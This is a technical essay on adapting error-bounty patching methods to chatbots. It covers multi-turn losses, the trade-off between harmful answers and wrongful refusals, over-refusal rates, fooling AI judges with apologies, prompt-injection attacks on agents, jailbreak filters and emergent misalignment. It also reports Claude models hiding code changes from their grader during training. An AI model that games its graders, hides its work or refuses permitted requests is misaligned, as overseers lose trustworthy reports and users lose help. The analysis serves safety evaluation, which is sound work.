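A *judge* is a person or a model that scores a generated output for harm or quality. Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine for children. The function g could be a small classifier that returns 1 for questions about children's doses. The fix h could be the same chatbot with an instruction to quote doses only from an approved list. The judge could be a pharmacist who scores a reply 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it isn't.

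### Why the gain formula still holds

A chatbot can give different responses to the same prompt. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that six models had refused, left out the clearly harmful ones, and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9 to 15.0 per cent of the prompts got at least one refusal and one answer. The range was 21.8 to 34.5 per cent under a looser rule for counting replies on which two judges disagreed.

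The loss on a prompt therefore has to be an average over the responses y that the model might give:

$$\ell_f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in three replies out of ten has a loss of 0.3 on that prompt. The overall loss L(f) is the average of ℓ_f(x) over all prompts. The patched model f′ draws its response from h when g(x) = 1 and from f otherwise, so

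$$L(f)-L(f')=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[g(x)\,(\ell_f(x)-\ell_h(x))\bigr]=\mu\Delta.$$

As with single predictions, nothing changes outside the group, because f and f′ give the same responses there with the same probabilities.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove the formula for models that return one fixed prediction per input. Their paper does not extend it to random responses, but the extension only replaces the loss of a prediction with an average loss. If the loss stays between 0 and 1, the limit on the number of updates and the bound on the size of the hidden test set still hold.

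The program can estimate the gain by collecting one response per model to each hidden prompt in the group. Adding prompts reduces the margin of error more than adding responses to the same prompts. In one of Jordan's experiments, going from 10 prompts to 60 reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7 percentage points, while collecting ten responses per prompt instead of one reduced it from 12.9 to 8.6.

### Patches inside conversations

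A patch that changes one reply in a conversation also changes what follows, because the user reacts to the new reply and the model takes it as input for the next one. Jordan found that refusing one request made some models more likely to grant the next and others less likely.

Suppose g matches the opening message in 200 of 1,000 test conversations. The current model's first reply is harmful in 40 of these, and a later reply is harmful in another 5. With the fix, the first reply is harmful in only 10. But the first replies are now vague, so users ask for the missing details and get harmful replies in another 45 conversations. If the program scores only first replies, the gain is 0.03. If it counts every conversation that contains a harmful reply, the fix raises the number from 45 to 55 and the gain is −0.01.

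Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A chatbot is a policy that chooses a reply given the conversation so far. The *performance difference lemma*, which goes back to their work, gives the total effect of switching policies. For a conversation with T replies, the version in *Performance Difference Lemma*, rewritten for losses, is

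$$L(f')-L(f)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim f'}\bigl[Q_t(s_t,f')-Q_t(s_t,f)\bigr].$$

Here L is the expected total loss of a conversation, and s_t is the conversation before reply t. Q_t(s_t, f′) is the expected loss from reply t to the end if f′ writes reply t and f writes the later ones. Q_t(s_t, f) is the same expected loss if f also writes reply t.

A test that scores single replies in stored transcripts gets this sum wrong in two ways. It ignores each reply's effect on later turns, and it uses the old model's conversations, while the sum averages over conversations the patched model would produce. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this second error doesn't affect the first turn, because no earlier reply has influenced it. In a worst-case bound from *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a change to the first of ten replies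 counts ten times as much as an equal change to the last.

Kakade and Langford point out that a new policy can choose better actions on average in the situations the old policy reaches, yet do much worse once it fully replaces the old one. Full replacement is safe if the new policy is at least as good at every point in the conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the lemma this way for language models, but a bounty can't check every point. Kakade and Langford instead mix in the new policy gradually. With an average advantage of 0.1 and a horizon of about ten turns, their formula would let the new policy write one reply in 400, which is too few for a safety fix to prevent much.

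Measuring whole conversations is simpler. The old and patched models behave identically until g first matches, so g matches at some point in the same share μ of conversations under both. If each conversation as a whole is given a loss from 0 to 1, and the patch lowers the average loss of the matching conversations by Δ, the overall loss again falls by μΔ. The owner has to run the conversations to the end with each model, using real people or a simulated user. This method still doesn't account for a user who gives up after a refusal and tries again in a new chat.

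Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, already reports scores of this kind in its Transparency Hub. In its election tests, another AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. When developers' software accessed the models directly, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99 per cent of conversations, compared with 93 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

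Single-turn scores are a poor substitute for multi-turn ones. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in four domains and found that spreading the same task over several turns lowered average accuracy by 36 percentage points. Adding a clarification that didn't change the task lowered it by another 4 points.

### How many refusals one harm is worth

If the loss measured only harm, a chatbot that refused every request would have zero loss and so be Bayes-optimal. The bounty would keep accepting fixes that made the model refuse more requests. The loss must therefore also count *wrongful refusals*, which are refusals of requests the model should have answered. The owner has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful response.

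Suppose 2 per cent of the prompts in a group are harmful and the current model answers them. It also answers the other 98 per cent, which are legitimate, and a proposed fix refuses the whole group. Counted in wrongful refusals per prompt, the fix has a loss of 0.98. The current model's loss depends on the exchange rate:

| | One harm counts as 20 wrongful refusals | One harm counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|
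| Current model's loss | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 | 0.02 × 100 = 2.00 |
| Fix's loss | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Current model's loss, rescaled | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Fix's loss, rescaled | 0.0490 | 0.0098 |
| Is the fix an improvement? | No | Yes |

The same fix makes the model worse at one exchange rate and better at the other, and data cannot settle which rate is right. The losses with and without the fix are equal at a rate of 49. If 10 per cent of the group's prompts were harmful and answered, refusing the whole group would reduce the loss at rates above 9. If half were, it would do so at rates above 1. The exchange rate determines how precisely a submitter has to identify the harmful prompts before refusal counts as a fix.

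The rescaled rows show each loss divided by the loss of one harm, so every response scores between 0 and 1. Rescaling doesn't change which model is better, but it makes the gains small. At a rate of 100, the fix lowers the rescaled loss on the group by 0.0102. With ε = 0.01 and the usual acceptance threshold of 0.0075, the program would accept the fix only if the group contained about three quarters of all prompts. An owner who wants to detect changes worth one wrongful refusal per 100 prompts would have to set ε at 0.0001. CertificateChecker would then need a million times as many hidden examples as it does at ε = 0.01.

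Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a decision about this tradeoff. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, because misuse could be catastrophic, though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users. The blocked queries went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users lost less from a false alarm than they would have from a refusal.

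In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these switches by about 85 per cent by rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it. Much of the improvement came from a better g, which separates harmless questions from risky ones more precisely, so the reduction doesn't show whether the company's implicit exchange rate changed. For the later Fable 5.1, which had stronger cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would continue to block some harmless uses.

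Making a single filter stricter generally means that it lets through fewer harmful requests but refuses more legitimate ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found this trade-off when it varied one filter's threshold. The threshold that best classified prompts was not necessarily the one that led to the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

The tradeoff between the rates of wrongful refusals and harmful answers can disappear when different models are compared. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). Airavata, for example, refused 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 per cent of harmful ones. A fix for such a model could reduce both kinds of error, which would be an improvement however the two are weighted. Replacing Haiku 4.5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 would have been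 such a fix in Anthropic's coding tests. The newer model refused 84.3 per cent of harmful requests, up from 66.6, and helped with 98.9 per cent of sensitive but permitted ones, up from 88.7.

Measured rates of wrongful refusal vary widely with the prompts. Jordan ran six models on several public test sets, and *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts.

| Prompts that a model should answer | Models | Wrongful refusals | Source |
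|---|---|---|---|
| 300 legitimate election requests | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.33% | Anthropic |
| XSTest, 250 prompts | Six models | 0.4–2.8% | Jordan |
| OR-Bench-Hard, 1,319 prompts | Six models | 6.2–32.8% | Jordan |
| FalseReject, 1,187 prompts | Six models | 15.2–45.2% | Jordan |
| 12 harmless biology prompts, five times each | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | *RefusalBench* |
| The same biology prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | *RefusalBench* |

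The hidden test set therefore needs the same mixture of prompts as real use, or the program will misjudge the loss from a fix that makes the model refuse. The program also has to count replies blocked by a filter as refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2 per cent of prompts, and Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4 per cent before the model could finish a reply.

### A limit for each kind of error

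An owner who can't set an exchange rate between harm and wrongful refusal can score the two separately, and the gain formula holds for each score. If the group in the example makes up 1 per cent of all prompts, the fix lowers the overall rate of harm by 0.02 percentage points and raises the rate of wrongful refusal by 0.98 percentage points. The owner might accept any fix that lowers harm by at least a set amount and keeps wrongful refusals below 1 per cent of all prompts. The limit should apply to the patched model as a whole, because twenty fixes that each add 0.1 percentage points would together add 2.

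If a bounty scores harm and wrongful refusals separately, its rules might let it accept fixes that undo each other forever. One fix might lower harm by 0.01 and raise wrongful refusals by 0.05, and the next might do the reverse. A combined loss prevents this because every accepted fix lowers it. The owner could instead require each fix to improve one score without worsening the other, but would then have to reject a fix that prevented a hundred harms and caused one wrongful refusal. Separate scores also make it unclear what counts as a repair, since an earlier version may have caused less harm on a group but refused more.

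*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, a training method that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives. The paper says this avoids the tradeoffs of a single reward, which seems too strong. When a model is at its limit for harm, any further gain in helpfulness has to fit within that limit, so the limit implies an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm.

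*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates the rate. The user sets a limit on harm, and the method uses a small calibration set to find harm's weight in a combined score. A bounty owner could do the same before the bounty opens and then keep the weight fixed, which would also prevent the circling.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The program sees only the judge's scores, so it measures the true gain only if the judge is right. Suppose the judge flags a share s of harmful responses and correctly passes a share c of harmless ones. If the true rate of harm is θ, the measured rate is

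$$s\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)=(1-c)+J\theta,\qquad J=s+c-1.$$

If s and c are the same for the current model and the fix, the term 1 − c cancels when the program subtracts one rate from the other, and the measured gain is J times the true gain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with error rates of 10 and 30 per cent. This means s = 0.9, c = 0.7 and J = 0.6, so a true gain of 0.01 is measured as 0.006, below a threshold of 0.0075. The owner could lower the threshold in proportion, but CertificateChecker's bound would then require almost five times as many hidden examples.

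If the judge's error rates differ between the current model and the fixed one, a fix that increases harm can appear to reduce it. Suppose 10 per cent of the current model's responses are harmful, and 15 per cent of the fixed model's. The judge flags 90 per cent of the current model's harmful responses but only 40 per cent of the fixed model's, perhaps because they are more politely phrased, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless responses from either model. The measured rate of harm then falls from 13.5 to 10.25 per cent, so the program accepts the fix even though the actual rate has risen.

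This can happen even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two AI judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Both judges were much worse at recognizing wrong answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen 2.5.

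Human labels can correct such errors, but each model being compared needs labels on its own responses. When Fiedler used one set of labels to correct both models' scores, the measured gap grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points in the wrong direction. A method that used separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 3 about 14 points ahead, roughly three times the true lead. In a bounty, every submission brings a new fix, so people would have to label some of the fixed model's responses each time. The owner could limit this work by having people label responses only for submissions that the automatic judge has passed.

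A submitter might also exploit a judge's weaknesses deliberately. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that AI judges reliably recognize refusals. But one judge gave an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 to replies that opened with a promise of a step-by-step guide and then stopped, although it was instructed to treat such replies as harmless. A fix that only deleted these empty promises would show a large gain without preventing any harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent, so a fix might only need to add an apology before the same dangerous answer.

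*A Coin Flip for Safety* also compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks on open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it included few of the plain refusals that judges find easy. But the judge in a bounty also has to be right on hard cases, since those are where a clever fix can gain the most.

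Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed and were still wrong. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70 per cent. An owner could restrict a bounty to those requests, but would then be ignoring the rest.

An AI judge's reliability also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges on the same replies in six languages. It measured how consistently each judge decided whether a reply was safe across the languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence, crime and similar topics, but only from 0.09 to 0.58 on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge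 had no score for the second group because it gave every reply the same verdict.

A list of refusal phrases would be cheaper to run than an AI judge but isn't accurate enough. Across all of Jordan's test prompts, such a list counted 32.8 per cent of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while two AI judges agreed that only 20.9 per cent were. The list overcounted because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the list missed many refusals, counting 7.0 per cent instead of 11.5 per cent.

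### Which failures fit

A failure suits this kind of bounty if a program can recognize the affected inputs and the owner trusts the score.

| Failure | Where the score comes from | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassifying toxic comments | Human labels | Good |
| Factual errors on a topic | An answer key | Good |
| Wrongful refusals | Prompts that experts have approved, plus a judge of the answer's quality | Good for clearly legitimate requests |
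| Harmful answers | A judge | Fair for overt harms such as violence, poor for advice in regulated fields |
| Sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing too readily) | An answer key or a judge | Only where the correct answer is clear |
| Deception | A record of what the model knew or did | Only where testers have such a record |
| Harmful actions by agents | The state of a test environment after the task | Only for actions that testers can stage and check |

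Toxicity classification already fits this form because the model's output is a label. Factual questions also require deciding how many right answers make up for a wrong one, because a model can decline to answer. Anthropic tests factual knowledge on 41 subjects and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so whether it improved depends on how the two are weighted.

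A bounty can score sycophancy by having a user state a wrong answer to a question with an answer key, then checking whether the model corrects it or agrees. Praise for a mediocre poem is harder to score. Anthropic has another AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for flattery, lying and six other kinds of misleading behaviour. These reviews are useful for comparing models, but a submitter competing for money would have a reason to look for replies that mislead the reviewer too.

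To score deception, testers have to know something the model might hide. Anthropic had caught Claude models during training hiding code changes from the system that graded their work. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of those sessions and asked it to summarise the work. The model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2 per cent of the time. If a fix raised this figure, the improvement could be measured, but only for concealment that people had already discovered.

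For *agents*, models that take actions such as running code or sending email, a program can sometimes check directly whether a message went out or a file disappeared, without a judge to interpret the text. Anthropic tests whether attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the emails and web pages it reads. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 per cent for Haiku 5.5.

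To submit an improvement like this, someone would need a g computed from everything the agent has read so far, because the hidden instruction may arrive partway through a task. The owner would have to run each task to the end with both models. The score would also have to cover the legitimate task, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would score perfectly.

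## Installing the fix in a generative model

The program places a fix for an income predictor in front of the old model, which still makes predictions for everyone outside the group. The owner of a language model can do the same with two complete models, but hosting a second one is expensive. Cheaper methods include adding text to the model's prompt or retraining it on the reported cases. Some of these also change responses to prompts outside the group, so overall error may not fall by μΔ.

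### The price of side effects

Let Γ be the average change in loss outside the group, which is positive if responses there get worse. The change in overall error is then

$$L(f')-L(f)=-\mu\Delta+(1-\mu)\Gamma.$$

ListUpdate guarantees that Γ is zero. If another kind of fix lowers the loss by 0.5 on a group that makes up 1 per cent of prompts, that contributes a gain of 0.005 overall. A rise of just over 0.5 percentage points in the average loss on the other 99 per cent cancels this gain, and any larger rise makes the model worse overall.

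CertificateChecker would not detect this, because it compares the two models only on hidden prompts in the group. The owner would have to compare them on all prompts, which gives a noisier estimate. Suppose the fix cuts bad responses from 60 to 10 per cent inside the group, and both models have a 5 per cent chance of giving a bad response to each prompt outside it. To estimate the gain with a standard error half its size, the owner needs about 920 test prompts if only the group's responses can change, and about 16,000 if any response can.

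The limit on the number of updates still holds as long as every accepted change lowers overall loss by a minimum amount. Groups are less protected than in a decision list, however, because a fix with side effects can hurt any group. In a decision list, an update for one group can hurt an earlier group only if the two share members.

### Where a fix can go

| Place | Responses outside the group | Running cost | How a repair works |
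|---|---|---|---|
| Router to another model | Unchanged | g on every prompt, plus a second model to host | Send the group back to an earlier route |
| Input or output filter | Unchanged | A classifier on every prompt or reply | Switch the filter off for the group |
| Prompt addition for everyone | Can change | A few extra tokens per prompt | Use the old prompt for the group, which requires a switch |
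| Prompt addition or adapter, switched on by g | Unchanged | g on every prompt, plus a small addition for the group | Switch the addition off for the group |
| Edit to the weights | Can change | Nothing extra | Keep the old weights and route the group to them |
| Retraining on reported cases | Can change | Nothing extra after training | Keep the old weights and route the group to them |

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that the program can load or leave out. Loading it only when g matches works like a router whose second model is the first model plus the adapter. Because this switch keeps Γ at zero, the owner can use almost any kind of fix behind it. In a conversation, the guarantee lasts only until g first matches.

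These additions can be tiny. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a prefix to make a flawed model imitate a safer one. The prefix consisted of 50 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers placed where the words of a prompt would go, and it increased the parameter count of Llama-2-7B by 0.003 per cent. It improved safety about as much as adapters with roughly 200 times as many parameters, whereas a plain instruction to generate safe responses helped only marginally. Arif and colleagues put the prefix in front of every prompt, but a bounty program could add it only for the group.

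Repairs need old versions of the model. Storing 200 old prefixes or adapters is easy, but 200 full copies of a model with eight billion parameters would take about 3.2 terabytes, and the program would need to keep some of them loaded. An owner who edits the weights will therefore probably skip repairs for single groups and, if something goes wrong, roll back the whole update, including the improvement.

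A router can send different matches to different places. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier that outputs which policy a prompt may violate and a confidence level. An application could block a prompt flagged with high confidence as a request for help with a cyberattack, and send a less certain case about regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

### Filters built from reported failures

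An input filter is a router that sends flagged prompts to a refusal instead of a second model. An output filter also checks the draft reply, so its group is a set of exchanges (prompts with their replies) rather than a set of prompts. It leaves all other replies unchanged, so the gain formula still holds if μ is the share of exchanges that the filter flags and Δ is the average fall in loss from replacing the replies in those exchanges.

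Filters ease one burden on bounty submitters, because a program can build g from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defender one successful example of each of six kinds of attack on a chatbot's safeguards. They had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each example, then fine-tuned an input classifier on these variations and harmless prompts. On average across three chatbots, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by more than 15 for modified versions, which the defender had not seen.

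Refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly. Another method in the study, which had a language model write text-matching rules, also did well on attacks of the same kinds, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the modified ones. The result depends on somebody recognizing a successful attack afterward, and attackers can adapt to the new filter.

Filters have since become more selective and need much less computation. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a two-stage system. A *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, screens every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a check that uses more computation. When they ran the system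 on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads everything.

The new system also judges each reply together with the prompt, whereas the old one judged them separately. With this change alone, human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. That difference could be due to chance. The evidence for the complete system is better. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found an attack that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. Experts outside the bounty programme had found such an attack on an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

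A bounty with ordinary settings would still reject this filter. If the filter changes 0.05 per cent of replies, it can lower overall loss by at most 0.0005, even if every reply it blocks would have been catastrophic. With ε = 0.01, the acceptance threshold is 15 times that amount. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring protection on deliberate attacks and refusals on ordinary traffic. A bounty for rare harms would also need two samples, and its owner would have to estimate how common attacks are, then combine the results using the chosen exchange rate between harms and refusals.

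### Side effects close to the reported failure

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activations while it runs, for instance by adding a vector that makes refusal more likely. It looks precise because it leaves the weights unchanged. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods on small open models. For each model, they took 50 prompts that had drawn harmful help from it and added 19 harmful variations of each. They also wrote ten similar but harmless prompts for each one, half with the same structure and half with the same alarming words.

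The table gives one result for each method, with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the measure of general ability.

| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST on Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
| AlphaSteer on Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 |
| AdaSteer on Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.85 |
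| AST on Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 |

An owner who checked CAST on Llama with MMLU alone would conclude that it had no side effects, although the model now refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours. AdaSteer on Mistral left nearly all the neighbours intact but greatly reduced general ability, so neither test can replace the other. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports a similar problem in fact editing, where most edited models looked like the original on questions based on MMLU but differed more clearly on questions closer to the edits.

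CAST has its own switch, which turns the steering on only when the activations match a pattern, but it evidently matched too much. In a bounty, these neighbours would fall inside g, so refusing them would lower Δ, but only if the hidden test set contained some of them. If they made up one prompt in a thousand, the extra refusals on Llama would add less than 0.0003 to the overall loss, even if each refusal received the maximum loss. That increase is too small to notice in the average, but the refusals would be a serious nuisance to someone who asks such questions every day. The owner can protect these people by naming the neighbours as a group and collecting enough test prompts for it.

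Permanent edits can do better than steering. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into changes to selected parts of the weights. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it raised a safety score from 49.9 to 88.1 per cent, while wrongful refusals on difficult but harmless prompts rose from 60.1 to 66.4 per cent. Steering that caused about as many wrongful refusals reached a safety score of only 60.5 per cent. However, the edit applies to every user and leaves the rate of wrongful refusals high.

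### Many edits to the same weights

A successful bounty would merge many fixes, so small side effects could add up. Researchers have studied this buildup most thoroughly for factual knowledge. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) changed 3,000 facts in Llama3-8B-Instruct with several methods and checked whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, and all scores are out of 100.

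| Method | New facts learned | Unrelated answers preserved | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.9 | 100 | 62.1 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

Ordinary training raises the probability of the new answer and lets the probabilities of all other words shift freely. KLOD stops raising it once it reaches a threshold, 85 per cent in these tests, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other words. KLOD preserved far more unrelated answers than the other methods, though fewer than half. But the model edited with KLOD gave the new answer to rephrased questions less often than the one edited with LocFT-BF (47.4 against 55.8).

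The test is harsher than a bounty would be. CertificateChecker allows at most 200 acceptances at ε = 0.01, and this dataset's facts are deliberately false, so the edits conflict with everything else the model has learned. On a second dataset, of ordinary questions and answers, KLOD scored 86.5 on preservation and LocFT-BF scored 51.2. UltraEdit's result should worry an owner most, because nearly all the unrelated answers changed while general ability hardly moved.

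### Retraining on reported cases

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, after which it gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). One explanation is that the model infers from bad examples what kind of author it should imitate.

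The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. The rise in misbehaviour, as a share of the largest rise possible, averaged 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen figure may be low because the training method adjusted only part of that model's unusual architecture. They trained each model on each dataset once, so the scores don't show how much results would vary between runs.

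For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and misbehaviour barely changed. This is encouraging for a bounty, because an honest fix consists of good answers. The danger is training examples with flaws the judge doesn't detect. Insecure code could pass a test of whether it works, lower the measured loss on the group, and make the model worse elsewhere.

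The usual check for such damage is weak. Most studies still use the eight general questions from the original work and report a single rate of bad answers. On average across the eight models, the insecure-code dataset produced a rate of zero on those questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

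Some researchers have reported that a little more training on good examples quickly reverses the damage from bad training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found the same. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model and even protect it against another round of bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent quick recovery largely disappeared, and bad training harmed the model again. An owner who retrains on corrected replies could make the same mistake, so corrections should resemble the originals in length and style.

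Prevention during training looks more promising. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that several kinds of harmful training data share. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. A bounty would still need tests in unusual contexts because, as Domingues and colleagues note, other remedies have produced models that pass standard evaluations but misbehave when a particular cue appears.

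### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Developers may also receive reports about a *reward model*, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, for example, which teaches the chatbot to ramble. Even a seemingly narrow correction to the reward model affects all of the chatbot's responses through the training that follows.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But the confidence expressed in the model's answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Neither figure changed when the model was trained without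 the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to cut hedges because they take up words and earn little reward.

If a bounty's loss had measured only long-windedness, this correction would have counted as a clear improvement. The spillover formula protects the owner only if the loss covers everything that matters, including qualities nobody has complained about yet.

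Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed collection of responses can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the newly trained chatbot writes responses that differ from those in the collection. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to optimize a chatbot against the corrected reward model and measure several qualities of what it then writes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough to establish success, though some may have succeeded. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting.

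*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that a correction for wordiness had gone too far. It tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the short one. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

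Fein and colleagues reduced length bias, whether it favoured longer or shorter answers, by removing one direction from the reward model's activations. Average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The same technique failed on sycophancy. When it made the reward models less willing to agree with users who were wrong, it also had some other bad effect, such as making them less willing to agree with users who were right. For a bias like that, an owner would do better to find a group of inputs on which agreement is usually a mistake and route them elsewhere, if anyone can define such a group.

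### Prompts chosen for the worst-off group

Changing the instructions requires fewer resources than any other fix, and software can now write and test dozens of versions. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined whether this helps the group that a model serves worst. One task was to recognize toxic comments that mention one of eight identities. On Gemma 3 12B, they compared an original prompt with 36 alternatives, 25 from automatic optimizers and 11 with a one-line change to the rule for doubtful cases.

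The best of the 36 prompts raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 1.9 percentage points. If all 36 had been as good as the original, noise alone would have made the best one look 2.7 points better on average. The prompts changed the model's answers mostly by making it more or less likely to call a comment toxic. None significantly improved accuracy on the whole test, and five significantly reduced it.

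A second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, showed a real gain of 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance. On a third task, toxicity in six languages, the usual measure, which is the score of the worst group, hid much of an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. But accuracy on German dipped, possibly by chance, making it the new worst language, so the worst group's score rose by only 2.4 points. A bounty avoids this problem because submitters name the group in advance.

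Four prompts, two for Amharic and two for one genre of text in the contradiction task, significantly improved Gemma's results on the group that was worst at the start. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the original prompt and did poorly on largely the same groups. None of the four gains carried over to either model, and three of the eight tests showed a significant loss. These losses suggest that the optimizers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes, because the effects of prompts that had been lucky on Gemma should have shrunk towards zero on the other models.

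### When the underlying model changes

Four prompts are a small sample, but they show why an owner can't simply move a list of fixes to the next model. Some fixes won't run at all because they fit only one set of weights. These include adapters, steering vectors, learned prefixes and filters that read activations. A filter that reads only text will still run, but the new model may write replies unlike those the filter was trained on.

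A fix that routes a group to a separate model still gives that group the same answers after the main model is replaced, which can be a problem. Suppose the old model had a loss of 0.30 on the group, the fix lowered it to 0.20, and the new model achieves 0.12 without the fix. If the owner keeps the fix, the group's loss is 0.08 higher than it would be without it.

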